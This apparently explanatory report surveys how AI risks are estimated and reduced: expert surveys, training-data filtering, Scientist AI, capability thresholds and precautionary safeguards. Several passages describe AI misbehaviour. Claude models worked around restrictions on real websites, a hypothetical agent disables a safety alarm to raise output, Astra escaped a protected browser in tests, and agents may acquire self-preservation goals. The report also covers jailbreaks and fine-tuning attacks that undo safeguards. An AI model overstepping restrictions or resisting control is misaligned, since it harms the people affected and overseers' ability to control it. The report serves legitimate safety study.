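| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
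| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty because they show only how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

Readers also cannot add the risks together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap, so an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under the first two rows.

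Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Much of the gap may come from their stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The survey counted either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, though the loss is far less serious.

Studies of a single scenario show more clearly what would have to happen. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published two in July 2026. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that causes $100 billion of damage, the same threshold as in the expert survey. Causing that much damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week, which is 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. The report found no single technical obstacle whose removal by AI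 would make such an attack possible. This finding is much easier to check than the experts' 21% estimate, but does not refute it, because the estimate covers many other kinds of attack.

The other study, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, is about malicious programs that spread from computer to computer. It reports a 2025 pilot survey that asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI had made the ability to develop elite hacking tools widely available. Under this assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These figures don't measure how likely AI is to make this ability widely available.

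Even the damage cybercrime already does is uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (March 2026) reviews 27 estimates and notes that without a reliable baseline, AI developers cannot easily tell when a model might exceed their damage limits.

Biological attacks are even harder to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident records, while biosecurity experts must reason about attacks that have never happened. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) avoids numbers for this reason. It divides a biological attack into seven steps and judges that the biological AI model ESM3 could make four of them easier. It uses the labels "likely", "realistic possibility" and "unlikely" to avoid making uncertain judgements look objective, but these labels can't be multiplied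 across the seven steps to give an overall probability.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores the risk of people losing control of an AI system instead of estimating its probability. It rates models on several risk factors, multiplies the ratings together and compares the result with how often the models failed in long simulated tasks. The correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failures. The score may help to compare models, but a doubled score does not mean that loss of control is twice as likely.

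### Counting crashes

Estimates are much more reliable when similar events happen often. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities, so it can count their crashes and miles. In its own published analyses, its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The result depends on which human drivers are chosen for comparison, but critics can use data to dispute that choice.

The safety record of driverless cars is less informative about rarer events. Suppose comparable human drivers cause one death every 100 million miles. In 300 million miles they would cause three deaths on average, but about 5% of the time they would cause none. So if driverless cars caused no deaths in that distance, it would be only moderately strong evidence that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

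A count of injury crashes also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt no one. Suppose several driverless cars drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction but hit nobody. The count would stay the same, although the cars could have killed road workers. An average over millions of ordinary miles can also hide a weakness in one unusual situation. If the cars share the same software, many of them may share that weakness, whereas human drivers do not automatically repeat one driver's mistake.

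### When a model has no fixed purpose

A taxi has one main job, and people largely agree on what counts as a crash. Ziosi and colleagues describe how each stage becomes much harder for a general-purpose model. Assessors normally start with a product's intended use, but the same language model may tutor a child, write software for a bank and advise a patient. Other companies may adapt it for purposes its developer never considered. Assessors should also look at foreseeable misuse, but most organisations do not list it systematically.

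Data on AI incidents is scarce and unrepresentative. Public databases rely heavily on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that attracted the most attention instead of the most common or serious ones. Developers can test a model before release but may miss abilities that appear when users give it better tools, more attempts or more computing time.

There is also little evidence of how well safeguards work. In the ransomware example, the company assumed that its measures would prevent three-quarters of the extra losses. An engineer can often look up how frequently a type of valve sticks, but many AI safeguards are too new to have a record like that.

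People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, adding safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Such thresholds are easier to test than a probability of harm, but they do not specify how much harm the company is prepared to accept.

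Some companies look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with something else, such as their previous model or a competitor's. If a company releases any model that is no more than 10% riskier than its last one, ten models in a row could pass while the risk grows to 2.6 times its original level. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the frog that does not notice the water slowly coming to the boil.

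There is also no agreed way to combine risks. A company could accept 20 risks one at a time without asking whether it would accept the total. Deaths, fraud and loss of privacy have no obvious common unit, and the worst outcomes can make the arithmetic useless. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then produce an infinite risk, and halving the probability would appear to leave the risk unchanged.

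### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which is that harm often comes from how people, machines and organisations interact, so an accident can happen even when every component works as intended. A list of component failures leaves out such accidents, so analysts who multiply the small failure probabilities of individual components can gain a false sense of control.

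One example is a model that American healthcare providers used to choose high-risk patients for extra care. It used the past cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how accurately it predicted costs might not have revealed the problem. Its developers were worried about bias but did not realise that their choice of measure was hiding it.

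A component can also be safe in one system and dangerous in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX 8 airliner was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

Kroll and colleagues are right that tests of a model alone cannot establish that a hospital can use it safely. Their objection applies less to methods that start with a harm and work backward, as Wisakanto and colleagues' approach allows. A team that began with "seriously ill patients are denied extra care" might well have asked how the model measured illness. But it would still have needed someone who knew that spending differed between groups of equally ill patients.

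Other analysts study how a system is controlled instead of how its components fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies this idea to AI that developers use inside their own companies, for example to change code. It defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop such changes in time to prevent serious harm. Suppose a reviewer needs two days to check a change, but the AI system makes a new one every hour that depends on the last. Unchecked changes would accumulate even if the reviewer and the system both did exactly what the company asked, and an analyst could identify this problem without estimating a failure rate.

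### Why make an estimate anyway?

A company that releases a model has in effect accepted its risks, whether or not anyone estimated them. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a rough estimate with stated assumptions is a better basis for decisions than calling a harm "plausible", because other people can examine and criticise it. Suppose outside testers found that the safeguards in the ransomware example prevented only half of the extra losses, instead of three-quarters. Anyone with the company's calculation could change that figure and find a residual risk of $35 million, well over the limit. If the company had said only that the model was safe enough, nobody could tell whether the testers' result should change its decision.

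This is a good argument for writing estimates down, but some estimates are much easier to check than others. Testers may be able to measure a safety filter's failure rate in a few days. But if a company estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, ten years without one will provide almost no evidence of whether the estimate was right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats it as an open question whether even highly skilled forecasters can usefully estimate how much a language model's abilities would help with one step of a cyberattack.

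A written estimate can also mislead people if they trust it more than the evidence justifies, or if the person who produced it had a reason to want a low figure. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that bad incentives could seriously distort an assessment. Outsiders can find some of these distortions if they have enough access to the model and the calculation. The total also covers only the scenarios somebody listed, so the $17.5 million in the ransomware example does not include attacks on hospitals, or any use of the model that the company's staff did not think of.

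## Can a hazard be removed from an AI system at its source?

If the company in the ransomware example could build a chatbot with no ability to write malicious software, it would not need to list all the ways criminals might use that ability. Emptying a tank of toxic gas has the same advantage. But the gas is in one known place, while the hazard in an AI system may lie in several.

Suppose a language model can give expert help with a dangerous virus. The hazard could be this ability and the scientific papers the model learned it from. It could also be the model's pursuit of goals, its connection to a laboratory's ordering system, or someone's decision to use such a powerful model for a job that doesn't need one. Removing the hazard would mean something different in each case.

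| Where the hazard lies | How to remove it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and training data | Leave the material out of training | Other capabilities, and information that users supply |
| Pursuit of goals | Build a system that only answers questions | People and programs that act on the answers |
| Tools and access | Disconnect the model | The capability, if someone reconnects it |
| Setting of use | Use a simpler system, or none | The risks of doing the job another way |

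### One model, many hazards

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) analyses the risks of AI using the distinction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The main concern with a system that detects skin cancer is the hazard, because a missed tumour can kill. A system that recommends videos does less harm to any one person, but it reaches everyone on a popular platform, so the main concern is exposure. The main concern with a robot companion for children or older people is their vulnerability.

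People can't stop a volcano from erupting, but they can sometimes eliminate a technological hazard, as several countries did by banning asbestos. The hazards of large language models are harder to eliminate because the models are what Zanotti and colleagues call "multi-hazard systems". The same model can misdiagnose a patient, lose an investor's money and write disinformation, and users keep finding new uses for it.

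Zanotti and colleagues conclude that nobody can reduce a hazard without specifying it, but that people can still keep language models out of settings where mistakes would be serious, such as medical diagnosis. They count this as reducing the hazard. A hospital that stops using the model does remove the hazard for itself, but the model is as capable as before for everyone else, and the restriction has only reduced their exposure to it.

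### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its training text, so a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing the text that contains it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

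Their filter had two stages. Software first searched every training document for terms taken from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need review. A small AI classifier could then review the rest and put the harmless ones back. The strongest version of the filter skipped this review and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training set.

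An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose 100,000 of 100 million documents are dangerous, and the first stage catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Without a review, the developer removes about 5 million harmless documents and misses 5,000 dangerous ones. If a reviewer checks the flagged documents with the same error rates, the developer removes only about 250,000 harmless documents, but nearly 10,000 dangerous ones remain.

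O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the usual multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so they also used a version in which the model had to assess each answer separately. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

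The results matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually train a model on unfiltered data and add safeguards afterwards, but other people can often undo those safeguards with a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

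Ordinary retraining can also damage safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on Wikipedia articles, one leading safeguard quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did not learn the missing biology. Kletz's removable fire insulation had a weakness similar to that of the failed safeguard.

### What filtering leaves behind

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much training. They suggest that an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good training material, since the fairly harmless documents and questions used in their tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. But nobody has worked out how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

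The filtered models could also use information they had not learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models did well. This may matter little if the passage simply states a dangerous fact, because the user can read it too, but it matters more if the user needs help understanding a hundred papers. A safeguard added after training made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

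Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made their models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be abusive or to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts. If they are right, deleting documents that contain lies probably won't make a model honest.

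### Finer filters

Removing whole documents can be wasteful and can miss short dangerous passages in otherwise harmless text. Earlier researchers had found that a language model trained on English documents learned basic French from occasional quoted phrases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous capabilities.

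An unfiltered model could match the largest model trained without medical tokens at predicting medical text using one 7,000th of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about one 30th. The models trained without medical tokens scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, although one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it.

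Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with suppression. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting a sample of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters. In the last two columns, higher numbers mean the model answered questions less well than the unfiltered one before this extra training.

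| Method | Medical text needed to catch up (million tokens) | Loss of medical ability | Loss of biology ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Removing tokens | 0.23 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Removing documents, then "unlearning" after training | 0.15 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Suppression made the lost ability about 20 times harder to restore than removing documents alone, and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than removing tokens. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. The advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest. It is uncertain whether this trend continues in the largest open-weight models, which have thousands of times as many parameters.

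### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to remove the hazard of cyberattacks from a leading new open-weight model by leaving related material out of its training. The released version solved 81% of the tasks on a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with this material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

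The cut therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but this may not much hinder a criminal who can try many targets.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model learned to hack from security material in its general training data and security exercises among its later training tasks, though nobody at Moonshot had set out to teach it to. Moonshot removed the security material and exercises but kept ordinary programming tasks.

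This had less effect than the biology filters, probably for two reasons. Moonshot built the new model on Kimi K3, so the cut could not remove what the older model had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on understanding how software works, which a model can learn from ordinary code. However, the test scores are not directly comparable, because answering questions about viruses is a different task from breaking into software.

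Moonshot also aimed only to keep open-weight models from extending the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, not to eliminate the ability. It stated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind the best closed models. Without the cut, the model would have beaten a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, on Moonshot's test, but it ended up below DeepSeek's score of 85.7%.

Other tests show that the released model is still very capable. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on three new ranges the model matched a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. It was the first open-weight model to do so. Moonshot released a less hazardous model than it could have, but people can now download a more capable hacking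 tool than before.

### Systems that predict but do not pursue goals

Another possible source of danger is an AI system's pursuit of goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that current training methods could produce AI agents with goals that nobody intended, such as preserving themselves. They propose developing a system without goals of its own, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty, so that the system would not treat one plausible theory as settled.

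Suppose a company asks an AI agent to maximise a chemical plant's output. The agent chooses actions for their effect on output, so it might switch off an alarm that keeps stopping production. A Scientist AI would only estimate how likely an accident is with the alarm on or off. It would have no output target, so it would not have the agent's reason to switch off the alarm.

Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Its designers would therefore have to avoid rewarding it for forecasts that came true only because people heard them.

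A more practical objection is that users can turn such a system back into an agent. A short program could query the system for the action that would raise output most, carry out that action and repeat. Together, the program and the system would pursue a goal, even though the system alone would not.

Companies have a strong reason to build agents, because customers will pay for systems that finish a job. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, and Constantin reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a percentage point behind one of Anthropic's models. A company that sold only predictions would give up much of this market.

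Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to check other systems. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. This may be more realistic than persuading everyone to stop building agents. But the hazard would remain because the agent would still exist, and the Scientist AI would protect people only if its estimates were good and nobody bypassed it.

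Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop this kind of AI, but developers of the leading models have continued to build agents. Companies were similarly reluctant to adopt Kletz's compact distillation machine.

### Withholding tools and access

A developer can also leave a model's abilities intact but take away its means of using them. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

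A model with no internet connection can't submit a form on a real website, whatever leads it to try, so the testers don't need to predict which website it might choose or which instruction it might misread. Anthropic could remove the connection without retraining the model.

The measure's reliability depends on how a company carries it out. Keeping the test computer physically disconnected from all outside networks is close to elimination, because little can go wrong unless someone connects it. Using software to block the model's requests on an online computer is an engineering control, and the software has to work every time.

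Disconnecting a model from the internet also makes a test less realistic. Developers may learn less about how the model behaves on real websites, and customers will probably want to use it online. A copy of the internet would help, but its makers would have to predict which parts of the real one matter. Suspending access therefore works better for tests that don't require the internet than for products whose main purpose is to use it.

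### A simpler system, or none

Many jobs don't need a general-purpose model. Suppose a hospital wants software to send incoming letters to the right department. It could use a language model that can also write programs and give medical advice, or a small classifier that can only choose one of ten department names. The classifier can't recommend a dangerous dose to a patient, though it can still send an urgent letter to the wrong department.

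Simplifying an AI system removes the hazards that come with extra abilities, but a bad decision about its main task, such as how to measure illness, can still hurt people. The American model that underestimated Black patients' needs, for example, had only a narrow task.

Not using AI removes every hazard of the AI system, but the job may still need doing. In an invented example, a skin cancer detector misses 5 of every 100 cancers, while doctors working without it miss 10. Removing the detector would eliminate its errors, but five more of every 100 cancers would be missed. The hospital should compare the total number of missed cancers with and without the detector, and also check whether doctors and the detector together would miss fewer than either alone.

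The same reasoning applies on a much larger scale to proposals to prohibit superintelligent AI. The main difference is that a hospital can count the cancers it missed and reverse its decision.

### Where does elimination rank?

Safety engineers disagree about how to adapt the workplace hierarchy of controls to AI. John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York proposed a hierarchy that ranks external engineered controls first and has no level for elimination. One such control might be a separate device that limits a robot arm's speed regardless of the AI system's commands.

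This order is reasonable for a company that has already decided to use AI in its factory. The speed limiter works even if nobody understands why the AI gave a bad command, and a manager can test it without studying the AI. But a team that starts with engineered controls never has to ask whether the robot needs AI or needs enough power to injure someone.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also from York, gives priority to eliminating hazards. It argues that developers should make a system safe through decisions taken from the start of development, and not rely on finding no problems just before release. Aircraft engineers likewise design planes to prevent accidents instead of merely checking that test planes don't crash.

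Yet in its example on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the paper states that there is too much training data for developers to design out dangerous capabilities completely. It then turns to training the model to behave well and adding further safeguards. Perfect removal may be impossible, but the amount of data is less of an obstacle than the paper suggests. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their whole training set in about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Deciding what counts as dangerous is probably harder than searching the documents.

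Kroll and colleagues argue that AI research pays too little attention to "inherently safe" designs, in which the hazard does not exist. They observe that most safety work tries to improve a model's behaviour, tests for known failures, adds filters or leaves users to watch for problems. Data filtering and Scientist AI are exceptions, but the criticism is mostly fair. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering dangerous material, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Moonshot's comparison of the same model with and without the material is therefore unusual.

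Kroll and colleagues study whole systems, so they would probably not be satisfied with a filtered model either. A hospital could buy a model trained without information about weapons and still use it to deny care to patients who need it. An inherently safer design for that hospital would include a better measure of illness, and filtering biology papers would not provide one.

### When the dangerous ability is the useful one

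The main objection to removing hazards from AI is that people often want the same abilities that make it dangerous. This is a bigger problem for some abilities than for others.

Detailed knowledge of how to make pathogens more dangerous is relatively easy to separate from other knowledge, because few users need it and much of it comes from a small part of the scientific literature. For the vaccine researchers who do need it, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps control of its model could store the sensitive papers separately and let only trusted users' sessions consult them. This relies on the filtered model's ability to use documents it is given, which is a weakness in an open-weight model.

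Separation isn't perfect even here, since Glarou and Jaggi's models lost biology ability. Developers also have to decide what to filter out, and a strict filter may remove papers that would help a doctor. But as with the tank at Bhopal, people can remove most of the hazard without giving up the main product.

Hacking ability is much harder to separate from the ability to defend software, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. A developer could train a model to find and repair faults and leave out exercises in breaking into computers, but the model might still learn much of what an attacker needs.

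The ability to act without supervision is even harder to remove, because people buy agents for that ability. A developer can limit which actions an agent may take, but a system that can take no actions is not an agent. Similarly, the flammability that makes petrol hazardous also makes it useful.

Partial removal can still be worthwhile if it delays the spread of a dangerous ability. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in offensive cyber tasks. Companies with early access to the closed models can use that time to find and fix flaws. If leaving out some training data gives them another month, the extra time could prevent attacks even though the open models will eventually catch up.

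## How is uncertainty about an AI system managed in practice?

Most AI systems in use keep the abilities that make them hazardous, so people have to make decisions about them without knowing exactly what they will do. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, even if testing has not established how dangerous it is. A hospital that then uses the model has to decide which of its answers to trust.

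### When a model should hand over to a person

Many models give a number with each answer that can be used to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. A skin cancer detector, for example, might report that a mole is harmless, with a 2% chance of error. If the estimates are good, about 2 in every 100 answers with a stated 2% chance of error turn out to be wrong. Users can also ask several separately trained models the same question, or ask one language model several times, and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

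The hospital can then let the model decide the easy cases and refer the rest to a doctor. It should refer a case if:

Chance of error × Harm from an error > Cost of referral

Suppose that missing a cancer does 1,000 units of harm and that the doctor's time needed to check a case is worth 5 units (all figures in this example are invented). The expected harm equals the value of the doctor's time when the chance of error is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%, so the hospital should refer any case above that. A mole with a 0.1% chance of error has an expected harm of 1 unit, which is less than the doctor's time is worth. At 4%, the expected harm is 40 units, so a doctor should check the mole.

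This assumes that the doctor makes no mistakes. If the doctor is wrong in 1% of the cases, referral removes only the difference between the two error rates, and the threshold rises to 1.5%.

Suppose the model classifies 10,000 moles as harmless. For 9,000 of them the chance of error is 0.1%, and for the other 1,000 it is 4%. The middle column of the table shows that following the rule costs far less than referring everybody or nobody. Now suppose that 500 of the 9,000 moles were photographed with a new camera, whose pictures look different from those in the model's training data. The model still gives them a 0.1% chance of error, but the true figure is 10%.

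| Policy | Total cost if the estimates are right | Total cost with the new camera |
|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 49,000 | 98,500 |
| Refer cases above 0.5% | 14,000 | 63,500 |
| Refer everybody | 50,000 | 50,000 |

With the new camera, the rule costs more than having a doctor check every mole. The rule never refers the 500 photographs to a doctor, because it relies on the estimate that is now wrong.

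The hospital could refer every photograph from an unfamiliar camera, whatever the model's estimate, but only if someone has realised that the camera matters. As a more general precaution, doctors could check a random sample of the confident cases. Checking 2% of the 9,000 would cost 900 units and include about ten photographs from the new camera. The doctors would then have a 65% chance of finding at least one missed cancer among those ten.

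Researchers proposed this use of uncertainty well before current language models. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney applied Möller and Hansson's four groups of safety principles to machine learning and treated letting a model decline a case as a form of "safe fail".

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, pointed out that there is often no human who can take over from the system. A car's automatic emergency brake has to act faster than any driver could, and braking by mistake can cause a crash. They suggested attaching a confidence level to every object the car detects, including the chance that the object is a "ghost" and does not exist, so that the braking decision can account for this uncertainty. But they also warned that neural networks, which usually do the detecting, tend to be unreliable on new kinds of input, and that changing a single pixel can be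 enough to cause an error. They admitted that parts of their proposal were sketchy and speculative.

### How often language models guess

A language model can answer that it does not know, but many models guess instead. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this tendency with hard factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and questions the model declined to answer.

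Leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

A rate of 59% does not mean 59% of a model's answers are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra knows more of the answers than almost any other model, so it has fewer occasions to guess. The table shows what three models would do with 100 questions, calculated from the accuracy figures, scores and rates that Artificial Analysis publishes.

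| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |

The firm's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which gives Claude Fable 5.2 67 points and Argon 46. If each wrong answer lost ten points instead of one, Argon would lead with 28, Carbon would have 8 and Fable would fall to −41. A pub quiz team would do better with Fable, since it loses nothing for wrong answers, while a pharmacist might prefer Argon. The pharmacist would still need somebody to answer the half of the questions that Argon doesn't, so referral would again add work.

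Models guess partly because of how people grade them. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If wrong answers lose a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average.

### Capability thresholds

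Before release, developers face a similar uncertainty, but about the whole model instead of one answer. Their main tool is the capability threshold, a description of something dangerous that a model might be able to do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, its members typically first test whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, they add safeguards, test those too, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

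OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds. In biology, a model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

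Anthropic's policy in 2025 also had a margin below each threshold. The company had to apply stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, but the test may understate its ability by 15 points because users will find better ways to get results from the model. The company should then add the safeguards at 65.

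This is the reasoning behind an engineer's safety factor, but nobody has a long record of how far tests understate the abilities of AI models. The phrase "sufficiently far" also leaves the size of the margin to the company.

Even so, a company using a margin adds safeguards unless it has evidence of safety, whereas under a plain threshold it adds them only when it has evidence of danger. With a margin, a weak or inconclusive test is therefore a reason to add safeguards.

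### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which it had never used before. The standard is meant for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the standard, but it could no longer rule this out because the model had done clearly better on the main tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

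The new safeguards included classifiers, which are AI models that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that reliably get past the safeguards. The company concentrated on blocking long sequences of instructions for making a weapon, and did not try to stop people from learning the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, which is easy to find.

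It also added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, which slows a thief no matter how they got in. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, a thief who could send out 1 gigabyte a second would have them all in about 17 minutes. At 10 megabytes a second, the theft would take about 28 hours, giving staff more time to notice it.

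Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. By September 2026, it had judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This supports one of Anthropic's reasons for acting early, which was to practise using the safeguards before it needed them, though it doesn't establish that Opus 4 was dangerous.

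OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reports that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging possibly unsafe ones for expert review. It quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

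*ChatGPT Agent*, an outside assessment by ailabwatch, concluded that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released a few months before without treating it as High. This could mean that the new safeguards were unnecessary or that o3 should have had them too. But similar test scores don't make the two models equally dangerous, because ChatGPT agent could do more with the same knowledge.

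In August 2025 OpenAI applied the same treatment to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. Such a precaution is hard to withdraw, because a company that can't rule out a danger in one model will rarely be able to rule it out in a more capable one. A year without an attack also wouldn't show whether the safeguards were necessary, since one would expect that both if they worked and if there was never any danger.

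### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The evidence was a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. OpenAI learned within a month that its suspicion was correct.

Without waiting for more tests, OpenAI moved work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

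OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training. The company therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and took full control of an operating system.

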